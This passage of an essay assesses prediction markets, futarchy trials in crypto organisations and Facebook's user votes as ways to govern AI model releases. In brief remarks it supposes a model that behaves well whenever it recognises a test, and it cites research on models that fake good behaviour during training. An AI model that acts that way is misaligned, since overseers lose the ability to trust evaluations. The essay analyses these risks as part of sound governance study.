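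Ford's market on car features is a closer parallel to safety testing, because employees had to predict how outsiders would judge something the company had designed. It was also the worst calibrated of the markets. Employees badly overestimated features that had only mixed support among themselves, and those features seem never to have reached the required focus-group score. The market ran in this form for only about two weeks, so traders had little time to learn. Ford still found the market useful, and later said trading had helped persuade it to drop a built-in bike carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner.

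Google's market also influenced managers. For six quarters in a row, the company had failed to hire a senior executive for a new project, and employees had bet heavily against success. One of Google's senior executives joked at a company meeting about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing", then announced changes to the search. Google filled the job that quarter.

A similar market might have helped OpenAI before the GPT-4o update of April 2025. If staff had been able to bet on whether OpenAI would withdraw the update within two weeks, the market would have expressed the testers' unease as a probability, and over many launches OpenAI could have learned how accurate these probabilities were. But the managers who chose to launch would also decide whether to withdraw, so they could settle the bet in their own favour by leaving a bad update online.

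Despite results like these, companies have been slow to adopt prediction markets, and Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes their record in business as mixed. Google opened its markets to the whole company, so it could not run them on its most secret projects. Unreleased frontier models would often be among a developer's most secret projects.

### What it costs to move a price

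A company might want its model to look safer than it is, and a rival might want it to look more dangerous. Economists have often argued that false prices don't last, because other traders profit by correcting them. To test this, Rasooly and Rozzi (*How manipulable are prediction markets?*, 2025) placed bets at random in 817 markets on Manifold, a website where users trade a play currency. Many of the markets were about politics, war or the progress of AI.

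The researchers randomly assigned each market to one of three groups with equal probability. They bought enough "yes" shares to raise the price by 5 percentage points in the first group, bought enough "no" shares to lower it by 5 points in the second, and did nothing in the third. They excluded any market where moving the price that far would have cost more than 200 units of play money. Users could convert their winnings into charitable donations at 100 units to the dollar, so each price change cost the equivalent of $2 or less.

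The bets created a gap of 10 points between the "yes" and "no" groups. Other traders reduced it to 7.5 points after a week and 6.9 after 30 days. After 60 days it was 5.6 points, so only about 44% of the effect had faded. The 60-day figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 8 points), but chance alone is very unlikely to explain it.

Busier markets recovered faster, as the figures after one week show.

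| Type of market | Gap in markets with more of this feature | Gap in other markets |
|---|---|---|
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 points | 8.1 points |
| Same question on Metaculus, another forecasting site | 5.3 points | 7.7 points |
| Number of traders | 6.7 points | 8.3 points |
| Number of comments | 6.9 points | 8.4 points |
| Total trading so far | 6.9 points | 8.1 points |

Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but all five are in the direction Rasooly and Rozzi's theory predicts. A trader who sees a price jump has to guess whether someone has new information. If Metaculus still shows the old probability, the jump looks more like a mistake. An AI company could get similar protection by asking a separate panel the same question and investigating whenever the two answers diverge.

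Prices did not fully return to their earlier levels even when traders had stronger financial incentives. In a follow-up experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi placed bets averaging $15.72 to move prices by 4 points in 110 Manifold markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars. Prices again moved part of the way back, but throughout the six days with complete data, they remained higher in the markets where the researchers had bet "yes".

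The pricing rule determines what such a push costs. Many Manifold markets use a constant-product rule, under which an automated trader holds a pool of "yes" and "no" shares and keeps the product of the two quantities constant. Each share pays 1 unit if its side turns out to be right. The market's probability of "yes" is the number of "no" shares divided by the total number of shares in the pool.

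When the pool holds 1,000 shares of each type, the probability is 50% and the product is 1,000,000. Someone who bets about 225 units on "no" first adds 225 shares of each type to the pool, making 1,225 of each. The bettor then receives about 409 "no" shares, enough to restore the product. That leaves 1,225 "yes" and 816 "no" shares in the pool, and the probability falls to 816/2,041, or 40%.

If the true probability is 50%, the manipulator's 408 shares are worth 204 units on average, so the expected loss is about 21 of the 225 units spent. In a market 1,000 times as large, with $1 million in the pool, someone could spend $225,000 and expect to lose about $21,000. A week's delay to a major AI launch would probably cost far more.

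A trader who is sure that 50% is right can restore the price with about 184 units, and can expect to gain the same 21 units that the manipulator loses. This expected gain gives traders a reason to correct manipulation. But the correction requires someone who has the money, is watching the market, and knows the right answer. In the experiment, the average market had only 27 traders by the time of the bet.

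The experiment may overstate the danger for an important market, because few people had much reason to care about these prices. A market that influenced the launch of a frontier model would attract more attention, but also better-funded manipulators who could keep betting, whereas Rasooly and Rozzi bet only once in each market. An adviser who sees a suspicious price can investigate it before acting. That safeguard is harder to keep when the price itself determines the action, as it does in some crypto organisations.

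### Betting with inside knowledge of AI launches

Public markets already take bets on when AI companies will release their models. In December 2025, a handful of accounts on Polymarket, a large prediction market, bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13. GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 in total (Drew, *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*). Before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000 on the right outcome within hours of the announcement (VCPost, *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading*, 2026).

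These patterns are suspicious but don't prove that anyone had inside information, since some people who bet on a launch date will be lucky. In the strongest case, OpenAI fired an employee who had used confidential company information in connection with prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, quoting WIRED, notes that OpenAI did not disclose what the employee had bet on, so the bets may not have been about a model. The same report describes 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts around events at OpenAI.

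A criminal case about Google search data shows how much an insider could know that market prices don't reflect. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer who had allegedly used confidential data to bet on the company's annual list of top searches. They say he risked about $2.75 million and made about $1.2 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). He bet that a particular singer would be the most-searched person of the year when market prices put the chance near zero (ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M*, 2026), and the singer came first. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that the engineer's lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges.

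Trades like these can make the price a more accurate forecast for everyone. If outsiders think a model has a 30% chance of appearing this week, an employee who knows it will can profit by buying until the price is close to 100%. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that prediction markets have courted insiders for this reason, claiming that insiders add a "signal".

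That accuracy can hurt the company, because a rival that sees the price jump can bring its own launch forward. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) argues that if speculators can spot an insider's bet on military action in time to copy it, so can a foreign intelligence service. A bet on whether an AI company will announce a dangerous capability could likewise alert people who want to steal the model.

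Bets can also change how employees behave. An engineer who has bet on a delay gains from finding a reason for one, and one who has bet on a launch gains from keeping quiet about a failed test. Employees with private information earn more if they hide it from colleagues until they have placed their bets. Traders who keep losing to insiders may leave, which leaves fewer people to correct the market's other errors.

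An internal market could keep much of the benefit while reducing these drawbacks. The company could limit stakes to small prizes, hide the price from outsiders, and bar people from betting on outcomes they control. It should also require employees to report serious faults directly, rather than leave others to infer them from a falling price. But if only the company can see the price, outsiders can't check whether it ignored a warning. Giving embedded assessors access to the trading history would partly solve that.

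### Pricing a catastrophe

Market prices may understate the risk of the worst outcomes even when traders are honest and well informed. Suppose traders agree that a catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening, and that in half of the cases where it happens, the winners would be dead or their money worthless. A contract that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens is then worth only $2.50 to them, and a reader would take the price to mean a 2.5% chance. If the catastrophe were human extinction, the contract would be worth nothing, however likely extinction was.

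Smaller disasters can instead push the price above the contract's expected value. A hospital that fears a cyberattack might pay $3 for a contract with an expected value of $2 because it would badly need the $100 payout after an attack, just as people buy insurance. The price therefore reflects both the probability of the disaster and how much people expect to need money afterwards.

Under the constant-product rule, it is also cheap to raise a false alarm when the probability is low. A pool with about 9,950 "yes" shares and 100 "no" shares has the same product as the one in the earlier example, but implies a probability of 1%. Raising that to 2% costs only about 42 units. If 1% was right, a trader would have to stake about 2,950 units to push the price back, for an expected profit of 12. If the money is tied up for a year, the return is 0.4%, less than a government bond would normally pay.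 A rival could therefore double the apparent risk of a launch without any trader finding it worthwhile to correct the price.

Hiding a real danger is harder than faking one. If the true risk were 2%, a developer would have to stake about 2,950 units to lower the market's estimate to 1%, and a trader could reverse this by staking 42 units, with an expected profit of 17. A thin market in rare disasters is therefore more vulnerable to sabotage by a competitor than to a cover-up by the developer, at least if some traders know the true risk.

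In a bet on disaster, the optimist can pay first so that the pessimist can enjoy the money before any catastrophe. The optimist gives the pessimist $100 now, and the pessimist repays it with extra interest if the world is still intact on an agreed date. But with an annual risk of 1%, the fair premium is only about one percentage point of interest, which is hard to distinguish from the interest a lender would charge for the risk that the borrower won't repay.

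A panel avoids the payout problem because an organisation can pay forecasters for their time whatever happens, but their forecasts are still hard to score. If no epidemic occurs in 2028, a forecast of 0.3% gets a Brier score of 0.000009 and a forecast of 1.5% gets 0.000225, both nearly perfect. Even 50 years without an epidemic would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate. The chance of such a run is 86% if the annual risk is 0.3% and 47% if it is 1.5%, a ratio of less than two to one.

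Forecasters can be scored sooner on events that would come before a disaster. A company could ask forecasters whether outside testers will find a general way past a model's safeguards within 30 days, whether novices with the model will complete a laboratory task that others cannot, or whether it will have to ban an account for attempted weapons work within six months. A forecaster's record on these questions is some evidence of judgment. A panel would still have to estimate how often such events lead to an epidemic, with almost no outcomes to learn from.

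## Letting market prices decide: futarchy trials in crypto organisations

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that an organisation should commit in advance to the option with the best market price, rather than treat the price as a forecast for someone to weigh before deciding. Crypto organisations, which hold money and make decisions through software on a blockchain, have tried this since 2023. Their markets have produced decisions quickly, but nobody has shown that those decisions are better than a committee's. The method also has a flaw that matters more for a model release than for a grant, because the price for releasing a model can depend on private information that traders expect the company to act on.

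### How a decision market works

Hanson describes the mechanism in *Futarchy Details* on Overcoming Bias. People in an organisation vote only on a measure that can be checked later. The organisation then opens one market for each option, and traders in each market forecast the measure assuming the organisation takes that option. At a fixed time the organisation compares the prices, takes the option with the best price, and cancels every trade in the other markets. To decide whether to fire its chief executive, for example, a company would compare forecasts of its share price if the executive leaves and if the executive stays.

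An AI company could use the same procedure to decide whether to release a model. Its measure might be the value that customers get from all its models over the next six months, minus $1 billion if there is a serious incident. Each contract pays $1 for every $1 million of that measure. If "release" contracts trade at $1,012 and "hold" contracts at $1,000, the company releases the model. Buyers of hold contracts then get their money back, while buyers of release contracts wait six months for a payout based on the measure.

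The $1 billion penalty is a value judgment, and it can determine whether the model is released. If the new model adds $50 million of value, releasing it is worthwhile only when the chance of an incident is below 5%. With a $300 million penalty, the limit would be about 17%.

### Why the price for releasing can mislead

Suppose half of the company's models are unsafe. A safe model has a 2% chance of causing an incident after release and an unsafe one has a 20% chance. The company's private tests identify each kind correctly 90% of the time, and it releases only models that pass. Of those, 90% are safe, so the chance of an incident after a release is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%.

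Traders who know this policy but not the test result should therefore price a release contract at $1,012 ($1,050 minus 3.8% of $1,000). The contract pays out only if the company releases the model, which it does only after a pass, so $1,012 is not what the company would get by releasing a model regardless of its tests.

| Which models the company releases | Chance of an incident | Value of a release contract |
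|---|---|---|
| Only models that pass | 3.8% | $1,012 |
| All models | 11% | $940 |
| Only models that fail | 18.2% | $868 |

A hold contract is worth $1,000 in every case. If managers saw the $1,012 price and stopped waiting for the tests, they would release models they should hold. The price is a good forecast only as long as the company doesn't use it to replace the tests.

The blogger Dynomight made this objection in *Prediction market does not imply causation* and returned to it in 2025 in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. A reader of Hanson's post gives another example. Boards usually fire a chief executive when the company is already in trouble, so traders might correctly forecast that revenue will collapse if the executive is fired, even though keeping the executive would not prevent the collapse.

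Hanson's main answer is to announce a clear decision time and make the market price binding rather than advisory. Traders could then no longer infer from a release that the model had passed. The price would fall to $940 and the company would hold the model back. That avoids the false reassurance but wastes the tests, since the company would also hold back models that had passed. To use the results, it would have to publish them or let its testers trade. The price would then be $1,012 after a pass and $868 after a fail, which is the information the company needs. But letting testers trade would also reward them for hiding their results from colleagues.

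News that arrives during trading may also lead a market to approve a bad proposal. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 post on an Ethereum research forum, gives the example of a $600,000 marketing campaign that is worth $1.2 million if it includes a promotion on a major exchange and $100,000 if it doesn't. With a 20% chance of the promotion, the campaign loses $280,000 on average. But the proposal is more likely to pass if the news about the promotion is good, so contracts that pay only if it passes are worth more than that average suggests. The post acknowledges that its calculation overstates the effect, but argues that the price can still be high enough for the market to approve a campaign that loses money on average. An AI developer might get a similar advantage by scheduling an important test result to come out during trading.

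### Releasing some models by lottery

Random decisions could fix this, because a lottery doesn't depend on anyone's private information. The bets would have to settle only when the lottery made the decision, and be cancelled otherwise. Traders would then forecast an 11% chance of an incident after a release, which is the true average risk of releasing an untested model. If the company instead settled bets on every release, releasing a random 1% of its models whatever the tests showed would raise the forecast only from 3.8% to 3.9%, because nearly all releases would still follow a pass.

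Hanson suggests making about 1% of decisions by lottery and accepts that this has a real downside. On average, the number of models that cause an ordinary incident would rise only slightly, from 1.9 to 1.99 out of every 100 the company builds. But the company would sometimes have to release a model that it believed had an 18% chance of causing a serious incident, and it would be hard to explain to the victims that a lottery had required the release. If the model's weights were open, the company could not withdraw it afterwards.

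If each bet had a 1% chance of being settled, a company that makes ten release decisions a year would also settle one only about once a decade. Few traders would study a model carefully for such a small chance of being paid. Holding some models at random would be much safer, but the company would learn nothing about what happens when it releases a model that failed its tests. A more practical experiment would randomise something small and reversible, such as which of two plausible safeguards a group of vetted testers gets.

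### When a trader profits from the worse option

Traders may have a reason to lie even without hidden test results. The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that a well-informed trader who doesn't care which option wins can sometimes profit by getting a worse one chosen (summarised in *Carroll Mechanisms*, Brown and McCormick, 2026). The trader earns money only on the option the organisation chooses, so may prefer the one whose price is most wrong.

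For example, a company might choose whichever of safeguards A and B has the lower forecast chance of a serious jailbreak within 30 days. The market forecast is 25% for A and 70% for B. One trader knows the true figures are 20% and 30%. The company pays traders $1,000 for each point by which they improve the Brier score.

If the trader corrects both forecasts, the company picks A and the trader can expect to earn only $2.50 (0.05² × $1,000). But if the trader corrects B to 30% and pushes A up to 35%, the company picks B, taking a 30% risk instead of 20%, and cancels the bets on A. The trader can then expect to earn $160 (0.4² × $1,000).

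Hanson finds this concern about manipulation hard to take seriously when many traders compete. In the example, a second informed trader could return A to 20% and expect to earn $22.50, while the manipulator would expect to lose $20. This argument is good for a public company's share price, but weaker for an unreleased model that only a few dozen people have tested, most of whom probably work together.

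Yiling Chen and co-authors found a general fix, which *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) explains and adapts to ordinary trading. The organisation gives every option some chance of being chosen, then divides each reward by the probability of the option it took. If the market's favourite has a 99% chance and the other option 1%, the company multiplies any reward on the other option by 100. The higher reward offsets the lower probability, so the trader's expected reward no longer depends on which option wins. In the example, an honest trader would now earn $162.50 on average and a manipulative one only $140.

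The drawback is that the company must sometimes take an option it expects to be worse. The same researchers warn in a later paper, *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023), that the rewards also become extreme. For an expected gain of $160 on safeguard B, the trader would have a 1% chance of winning or losing $40,000. Raising the probability of choosing the worse option would make the rewards less extreme but the decisions worse.

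Wang and Pfeiffer propose scoring traders against something other than the outcome of the decision. A company could commission an independent test of the model, keep the result sealed, and pay traders for predicting it. The company could then always choose the best-looking option, because the traders' pay would not depend on its choice. This would also produce an answer before any release. So far Wang and Pfeiffer have tried the idea only in simulations. It also requires the sealed result to be a good guide to real harm, which it would not be if the model behaved well whenever it recognised a test.

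### Optimism's contest between a market and a council

In 2025, Optimism, an organisation that runs a blockchain network built on Ethereum, compared a market with a committee. The market and the organisation's grants council each picked five projects from the same list of 22 to receive 100,000 of Optimism's tokens. Optimism measured the picks by how much the value of users' deposits in each project grew over 84 days on its network and related blockchains.

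Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades, after the organisers had removed 4,122 suspected bots. The forecasters used play money, and about 89% of them had never taken part in Optimism's governance before.

Both methods picked Rocket Pool and SuperForm. In total, the market's picks grew by about $32.5 million more than the council's. Most of the difference came from one project, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of selection. The market picked the two projects that grew most, but also the one that did worst of all those either method selected. Because the groups differed by only three projects each, this is very weak evidence that the market chose better.

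The forecasts were much too high. Traders expected the five winners to gain about $239 million in total, but the actual gain was around $31 million, according to a council member's comment on the results. Rocket Pool had the highest forecast, $59 million, and stayed at zero, apparently because people were confused about which of its deposits would count. Optimism suggests that forecasters had nothing to lose by guessing high, and that some may have been trying to win grants for their favourites.

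A market can overestimate every project and still rank them usefully. That may be enough for dividing up grants, but not for a release decision that depends on whether a risk is above or below 5%. Even the ranking was sometimes close to arbitrary, since the projects in fifth and sixth place had forecasts less than 0.1% apart, but only one got a grant. Hanson would approve a proposal only if a statistical test showed that the price difference was unlikely to be noise.

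The council may also have performed worse than usual. The same member complained that it had received little more than a list of names and had left some of its own voting slots blank. Someone replying on Optimism's behalf said the council had been free to run its usual process and the Optimism Foundation had advised it to do so. The member thought a random selection of projects would have been a better comparison.

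Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* later looked at whether the market's grants had caused any growth. Projects that received a grant grew more, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysts accounted for how fast each project had been growing before. The sample was too small to rule out an effect. However, forecasters in the contest had to predict only how much a project would grow with a grant, so a project that was going to grow anyway could beat one that needed the money.

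### A second trial with real money

The Uniswap Foundation, which supports a large crypto exchange, fixed that fault in July 2025. According to *Case Study* (Geer, 2025), the foundation opened two markets for each of four lending projects, one forecasting deposits with a $100,000 grant and one without. The grant would go to the project with the largest gap between the two forecasts. In five days, 29 forecasters traded more than $70,000 of real money, and Morpho won the grant.

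Morpho's deposits then averaged $207 million over 30 days, 11.8% more than expected. That forecast was far closer than Optimism's, though one project is not much of a test. The result also doesn't show that Morpho was the right choice, because nobody can observe how it would have done without the grant, or how the other three would have done with one. Using real money had a drawback too. Geer reports that insiders had more influence than the foundation had anticipated, and an applicant could reasonably spend thousands of dollars raising its own price to win $100,000.

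### MetaDAO's record

MetaDAO, on the Solana blockchain, has used decision markets for longer than either. It judges each proposal by the price of the organisation's own token. People trade the token in a "pass" market and a "fail" market, and the proposal passes if the price is sufficiently higher in the pass market.

*The State of Onchain Futarchy* (2025), by Galaxy, a financial firm that invests in crypto, counts 62 decisions in nine organisations from November 2023 to early 2025. After May 2024, participants made 10,318 trades worth $2.26 million in total, or roughly $54,000 per decision. Sanctum, one of the organisations, attracted 1,648 traders over four decisions, but some may have traded in the hope of qualifying for free tokens. A founder of MetaDAO said in Blockworks' *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model* that he had underestimated how hard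 it is for people to learn the system.

The method has since spread, and by October 2026 decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 crypto organisations, according to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*. MetaDAO also helps new projects raise money and then run themselves by futarchy. It launched six in the last quarter of 2025, up from one in each earlier quarter (Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*). But its revenue fell by almost 80% in the following quarter, to $556,000 (Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere*). Both the growth and the fall depend heavily on the crypto market, so they are weak evidence about the quality of MetaDAO's decisions.

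The individual decisions are more informative. In one, MetaDAO's team proposed selling $6 million of new tokens to two venture capital firms at 30–40% below the market price. The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* reports that traders rejected the sale, although the organisation had only about $1.8 million in cash. In July 2026 the token was still worth more than the $4.08 the firms would have paid. This mildly supports the traders' decision, but the money might have helped MetaDAO grow. Traders approved other sales that raised more than $13 million, so they were not simply opposed to the team or to outside investors.

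The best-known attempt at manipulation also failed. Ben Hawkins proposed to buy $50,000 of MetaDAO's tokens below the market price and spent $250,000 trying to push the proposal through, as the founder recounts in Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*. Other traders bet against him and the proposal failed.

Hawkins's failed attempt may have cost him very little, although people often cite it as proof that futarchy resists manipulation. He made at least a large part of his trades in the pass market, and MetaDAO cancels those trades when a proposal fails. A manipulator in that market can therefore lose money only if the proposal passes. Someone whose first attempt fails can recover most of the money and try again when fewer traders are watching.

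### How a proposer can win without improving anything

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes several ways to exploit these rules. In all its examples, a proposal passes if the pass price is at least 2% above the fail price.

In the simplest manipulation, someone asks an organisation for a useless $1 million consulting contract. The token should be worth $1.00 if the proposal fails and $0.98 if it passes. The proposer buys in the pass market at $1.02, overpaying by 4 cents per token. If other traders sell 10 million tokens at that price, the manipulation costs $400,000 and brings in $1 million. All token holders share the loss, and many won't sell over a 2% drop.

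A subtler proposer could promise real work and then not do it. Suppose an organisation pays $300,000 for a partnership that would be worth the price, and the work would cost the proposer $180,000. If propping up the pass price costs only $120,000, the proposer can skip the work and still profit. An AI developer could similarly win approval by promising a year of expensive monitoring, then decide after launch whether providing it or losing its bets would be cheaper.

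A threat can also get a proposal passed. In another example, a company that supplies trading liquidity wants $500,000 for a service worth $100,000, and threatens to withdraw if it doesn't get the money. The threat lowers the fail price from $1.00 to $0.965, so the proposal can pass with a pass price of $0.99. Traders are pricing both options correctly, but the organisation has rewarded a threat. This example transfers most easily to AI, where a developer could threaten to publish a model's weights, or to move abroad, if the market decided against a hosted release.

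One reply to the post argues that a payment that costs 2% might lower the pass price by 5–10%, because people will expect more bad payments once an organisation approves one. A drop that large would stop some manipulators, but only if enough traders sell, and it offers little protection against a credible threat.

The post's solution is to have people review proposals, reject vague ones and penalise threats, though it concedes that these reviewers could let through their own bad proposals and block other people's. At MetaDAO, three of six designated key holders can already remove or cancel a proposal together, according to a disclosure on Blockworks. An AI company that adopted futarchy would probably want a similar override, which would leave it with an internal safety board again, advised by a market.

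### Choosing AI safety research by market

One trial has applied the method to AI safety, though only to choose research projects. In autumn 2025, the AI safety startup Geodesic invited anyone to trade on nine proposals through Manifold, a play-money site (*AI Safety Research Futarchy*, 2025). Geodesic picked the proposal with the best forecast in each of three groups. One winning proposal was to study whether a model that fakes good behaviour during training keeps its original goals.

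There are no published results yet on whether the markets chose well. Geodesic used five measures, including whether a project produces a paper within nine months, whether a leading conference accepts it, and whether it gets ten citations within a year. A paper that appeared in the summer of 2026 would not have a final citation count until the summer of 2027. Even then, nobody will know how the six rejected projects would have done.

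A trader found a flaw in the scoring while the markets were open. The conference and citation markets counted only if a project produced a paper, but Geodesic gave each of them the same weight as the market on whether there would be one. A project with an 80% chance of a paper and, if it produced one, a 50% chance of success on each of the other two measures would score 180 points. A project with only a 20% chance of a paper, but certain success if it produced one, would score 220, despite being half as likely to end up with an accepted paper (20% against 40%). Geodesic confirmed that the weaker project would win, but thought such a case unlikely and preferred a score that was easy to add up.

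### What a release market would have to measure

Choosing a measure for a model release would be much harder than choosing a citation count. A company's share price is available every day and reflects some harms, such as lawsuits and lost customers, but it leaves out most of the harm to people who never dealt with the company. Hanson's hardest unsolved problem is similar. He admits that a market may approve proposals that mainly move wealth from some owners to others, and he is not sure how to prevent this. A risky release similarly moves risk from shareholders to the public.

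A measure based only on harm would have the opposite fault, because withholding a model almost always causes less harm than releasing it. The measure therefore has to include benefits and weigh them against incidents. Someone outside the company also has to decide what counts as an incident, or the company could improve its score by investigating less.

Prices also depend on what traders expect to happen if a model is held. If they expect it to come out a few weeks later anyway, the prices for holding and releasing will be nearly the same, however dangerous the model is. Traders could realistically have expected this in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and released its successor within two months. Hanson suggests first asking whether to commit to a long delay if the proposal fails. For a model, traders might compare a release now with a hold of at least six months.

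Monroe and Waggoner (2024), in *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions*, propose a way to include people who have no vote without putting everything into one measure. Participants first forecast how each option would affect these outsiders. They then buy votes for the option they prefer. The total price rises with the square of the number of votes, so ten votes cost 100 times as much as one. The mechanism adds simulated voters to represent the outsiders and weights them according to the forecasts. If participants would gain $50 million from a release but the forecasts put the harm to outsiders at $80 million, the result should usually be to hold the model back.

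They prove that with two options the result approaches the best possible one as the total value at stake grows relative to the largest individual stake. Their upper bound on the shortfall is inversely proportional to that ratio raised to the power of 2/5, so a ratio 32 times as large makes the bound four times smaller. This is encouraging for a city choosing between two parks, but the guarantee is much weaker if the developer's own stake is a large part of the total, as it may be in a release decision. The mechanism also chooses partly at random, and someone still has to observe the effect on outsiders afterwards.

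For the most serious harms, no measure meets these conditions. An engineered epidemic might come years after a release, and investigators might never learn whether a model had contributed. A six-month contract would pay out as if nothing had gone wrong. A longer one would have the same payout problems as any bet on catastrophe.

Adding a huge penalty for catastrophe would not solve this. If the measure counted a catastrophe as a $10 trillion loss, an error of 0.05 percentage points in its forecast probability would change the result by $5 billion, which is 100 times the $50 million benefit of the release in the earlier example. The decision would depend almost entirely on the forecast probability of catastrophe, which is the number traders are worst at estimating and others can distort most cheaply.

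A decision market is better suited to choosing between two jailbreak filters for a hosted model that experts have already cleared of such risks. Testers could measure the result within 30 days, and the company could switch to the other filter if the traders were wrong.

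## Votes and assemblies of users: Facebook and later experiments

Facebook let its users vote on its governing documents between 2009 and 2012. Fewer than one user in 300 ever took part, and Facebook ended the system even though 88% of those who voted opposed the change. Companies seeking public input on AI have since consulted groups of about 500 to 1,500 people and kept the final decision for themselves.

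### Facebook's three votes

In February 2009 users protested against new terms that let Facebook keep using their information indefinitely after they left. Facebook backed down and promised them a vote on future terms. Facebook (2009) announced that a result would be binding if more than 30% of active users took part. Later proposals would go to a vote only if they attracted more than 7,000 comments. The company would still make "independent decisions about the timing and rollout of products", so these votes were closer to a ballot on an AI company's safety framework than to one on whether to release a model.

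| Vote | Ballots cast | Turnout | Ballots needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Over 600,000 | 0.32% | About 60 million | 74% for the new documents |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 0.04% | Over 270 million | 87% against |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 0.06% | About 318 million | 88% against |

Facebook had about 1.06 billion active users by the last vote, according to *A Democracy called Facebook?* by Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, so meeting the threshold would have taken more than 300 million ballots, about 475 times the actual turnout. BuzzFeed pointed out that only about 120 million Americans voted in that year's presidential election.

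Facebook adopted its own proposal after every user vote. In 2009 most voters supported the proposal, and the company waived the turnout threshold, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). Facebook also said it would consider lowering the threshold, ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* reports, but it never lowered it. In two votes in 2012, most voters opposed Facebook's proposal, and each time the company treated the result as advisory because turnout was too low.

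The last proposal abolished the votes, changed the message settings and let Facebook combine people's Instagram data with their profiles. Users could only accept or reject the whole package. Some of the 589,141 people who voted against it may have cared more about their data than about their right to vote.

Facebook gave two main arguments for ending the system. It said that being a public company and answering to regulators, including the US Federal Trade Commission, gave it "a new layer of accountability" (Schrage, *The Facebook Site Governance Vote*, 2012). It also argued that the 7,000-comment rule rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality (Schrage, *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, 2012). The second argument is fair, because the threshold stayed at 7,000 as the site grew. eWeek's *Facebook to End User Voting on Privacy Policies* notes that growth made it easier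 to trigger a vote but harder to make the result binding.

Comments may have achieved more than ballots. Schrage, a Facebook vice president, credited them with dozens of substantive changes by June 2012. Engelmann and colleagues thought the comments had little or no influence on the actual decisions. Both could be right if comments improved the wording of policies Facebook had already chosen.

### Why so few people voted

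Many users did not know about the votes. *Your Voice–Your Vote?* (Schaeffer, 2012) reports that in June 2012 Facebook notified only people who followed its governance page, about 2 million users, or 0.2% of the total. For the December vote, Facebook used emails and news feeds (Schrage, 2012, *Our Site Governance Vote*), and the number of ballots nearly doubled, but some users found the email in their spam folder only after voting had closed.

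Facebook could have done more to raise turnout in its user votes. Engelmann and colleagues cite an experiment on 61 million users in which the site's messages significantly affected turnout in the 2010 US congressional elections. Telling people that their friends had voted worked especially well, but Facebook didn't use this method for its own ballots.

Even with better publicity, 318 million votes would have been unlikely. In June 2012 voters had to compare two long documents without a summary of the differences, and the new one alone was 37,000 characters long, or roughly 6,000 words. Anyone who made the comparison gained very little influence over a result that would almost certainly be advisory.

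The threshold also gave supporters of a proposal a reason not to vote. Suppose that 290 million of a billion users oppose a change and 100 million support it. If they all vote, turnout is 39% and the change fails. If the supporters abstain, turnout is 29%, the result is only advisory, and Facebook can go ahead. Opponents could be sure of winning only if 300 million of them voted.

Five Cambridge researchers had predicted much of this before the first vote, in *Comments on Facebook's Proposed Governance Scheme* (Bonneau, Preibusch and colleagues, 2009). They called the plan "democracy theatre". Facebook would write the options, decide how prominently to advertise the ballot, and define who counted as an active user. They feared Facebook might count everyone who had ever signed up. It counted only people who had logged on in the previous 30 days, but turnout still fell far short of the threshold.

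### What a lower threshold would have risked

If Facebook had set the turnout threshold at 0.05% of users, about 530,000 ballots would have made the December 2012 vote binding, and users would have kept their right to vote. But a majority of just over 265,000 people could then have decided for more than a billion.

An organised campaign can recruit a group of that size. The privacy activist Max Schrems set up a website that helped bring in the 7,000 comments needed to force the June 2012 vote, and many users pasted in the same ready-made text. Engelmann and colleagues analysed 5,269 comments from the final vote and found that many had little to do with the proposal. Some users posted legal-sounding declarations, wrongly believing these would stop Facebook from using their data. Schrems was campaigning for privacy, but a company's competitor could use the same methods. So could someone with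 fake accounts, since 50,000 of them would have supplied nearly a tenth of the 530,000 ballots. Crypto organisations avoid the problem of fake accounts by counting tokens instead of people, but this lets people gain votes by buying tokens.

Engelmann and colleagues want future schemes to drop unrealistic turnout requirements. A low threshold is safer if reaching it triggers a review than if it decides the outcome. For example, an AI company that received 500,000 objections might have to delay a launch by two weeks and answer the main complaints in writing. A campaign that abused this rule could cause a needless two-week delay, but it could not force the company to release a dangerous model.

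A large turnout of volunteers is also weak evidence of what other users think. If Facebook had asked 1,000 users chosen at random and 88% had opposed the change, the true figure for all users would probably have been within about 2 percentage points of that. This calculation doesn't apply to the 668,872 people who voted, because they were not a random sample.

### Assemblies: a sample that hears the evidence first

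A citizens' assembly uses such a sample. The organisers choose people by lot so that the group resembles the population, give them balanced information, let them question experts, and ask for their views after they have discussed the subject. People with strong opinions can't flood the assembly as they can an open vote. Most members would never have read 6,000 words of policy on their own, but the assembly gives them the time and help to do it. The drawback, as with the bird flu board, is that whoever chooses the evidence can influence the members.

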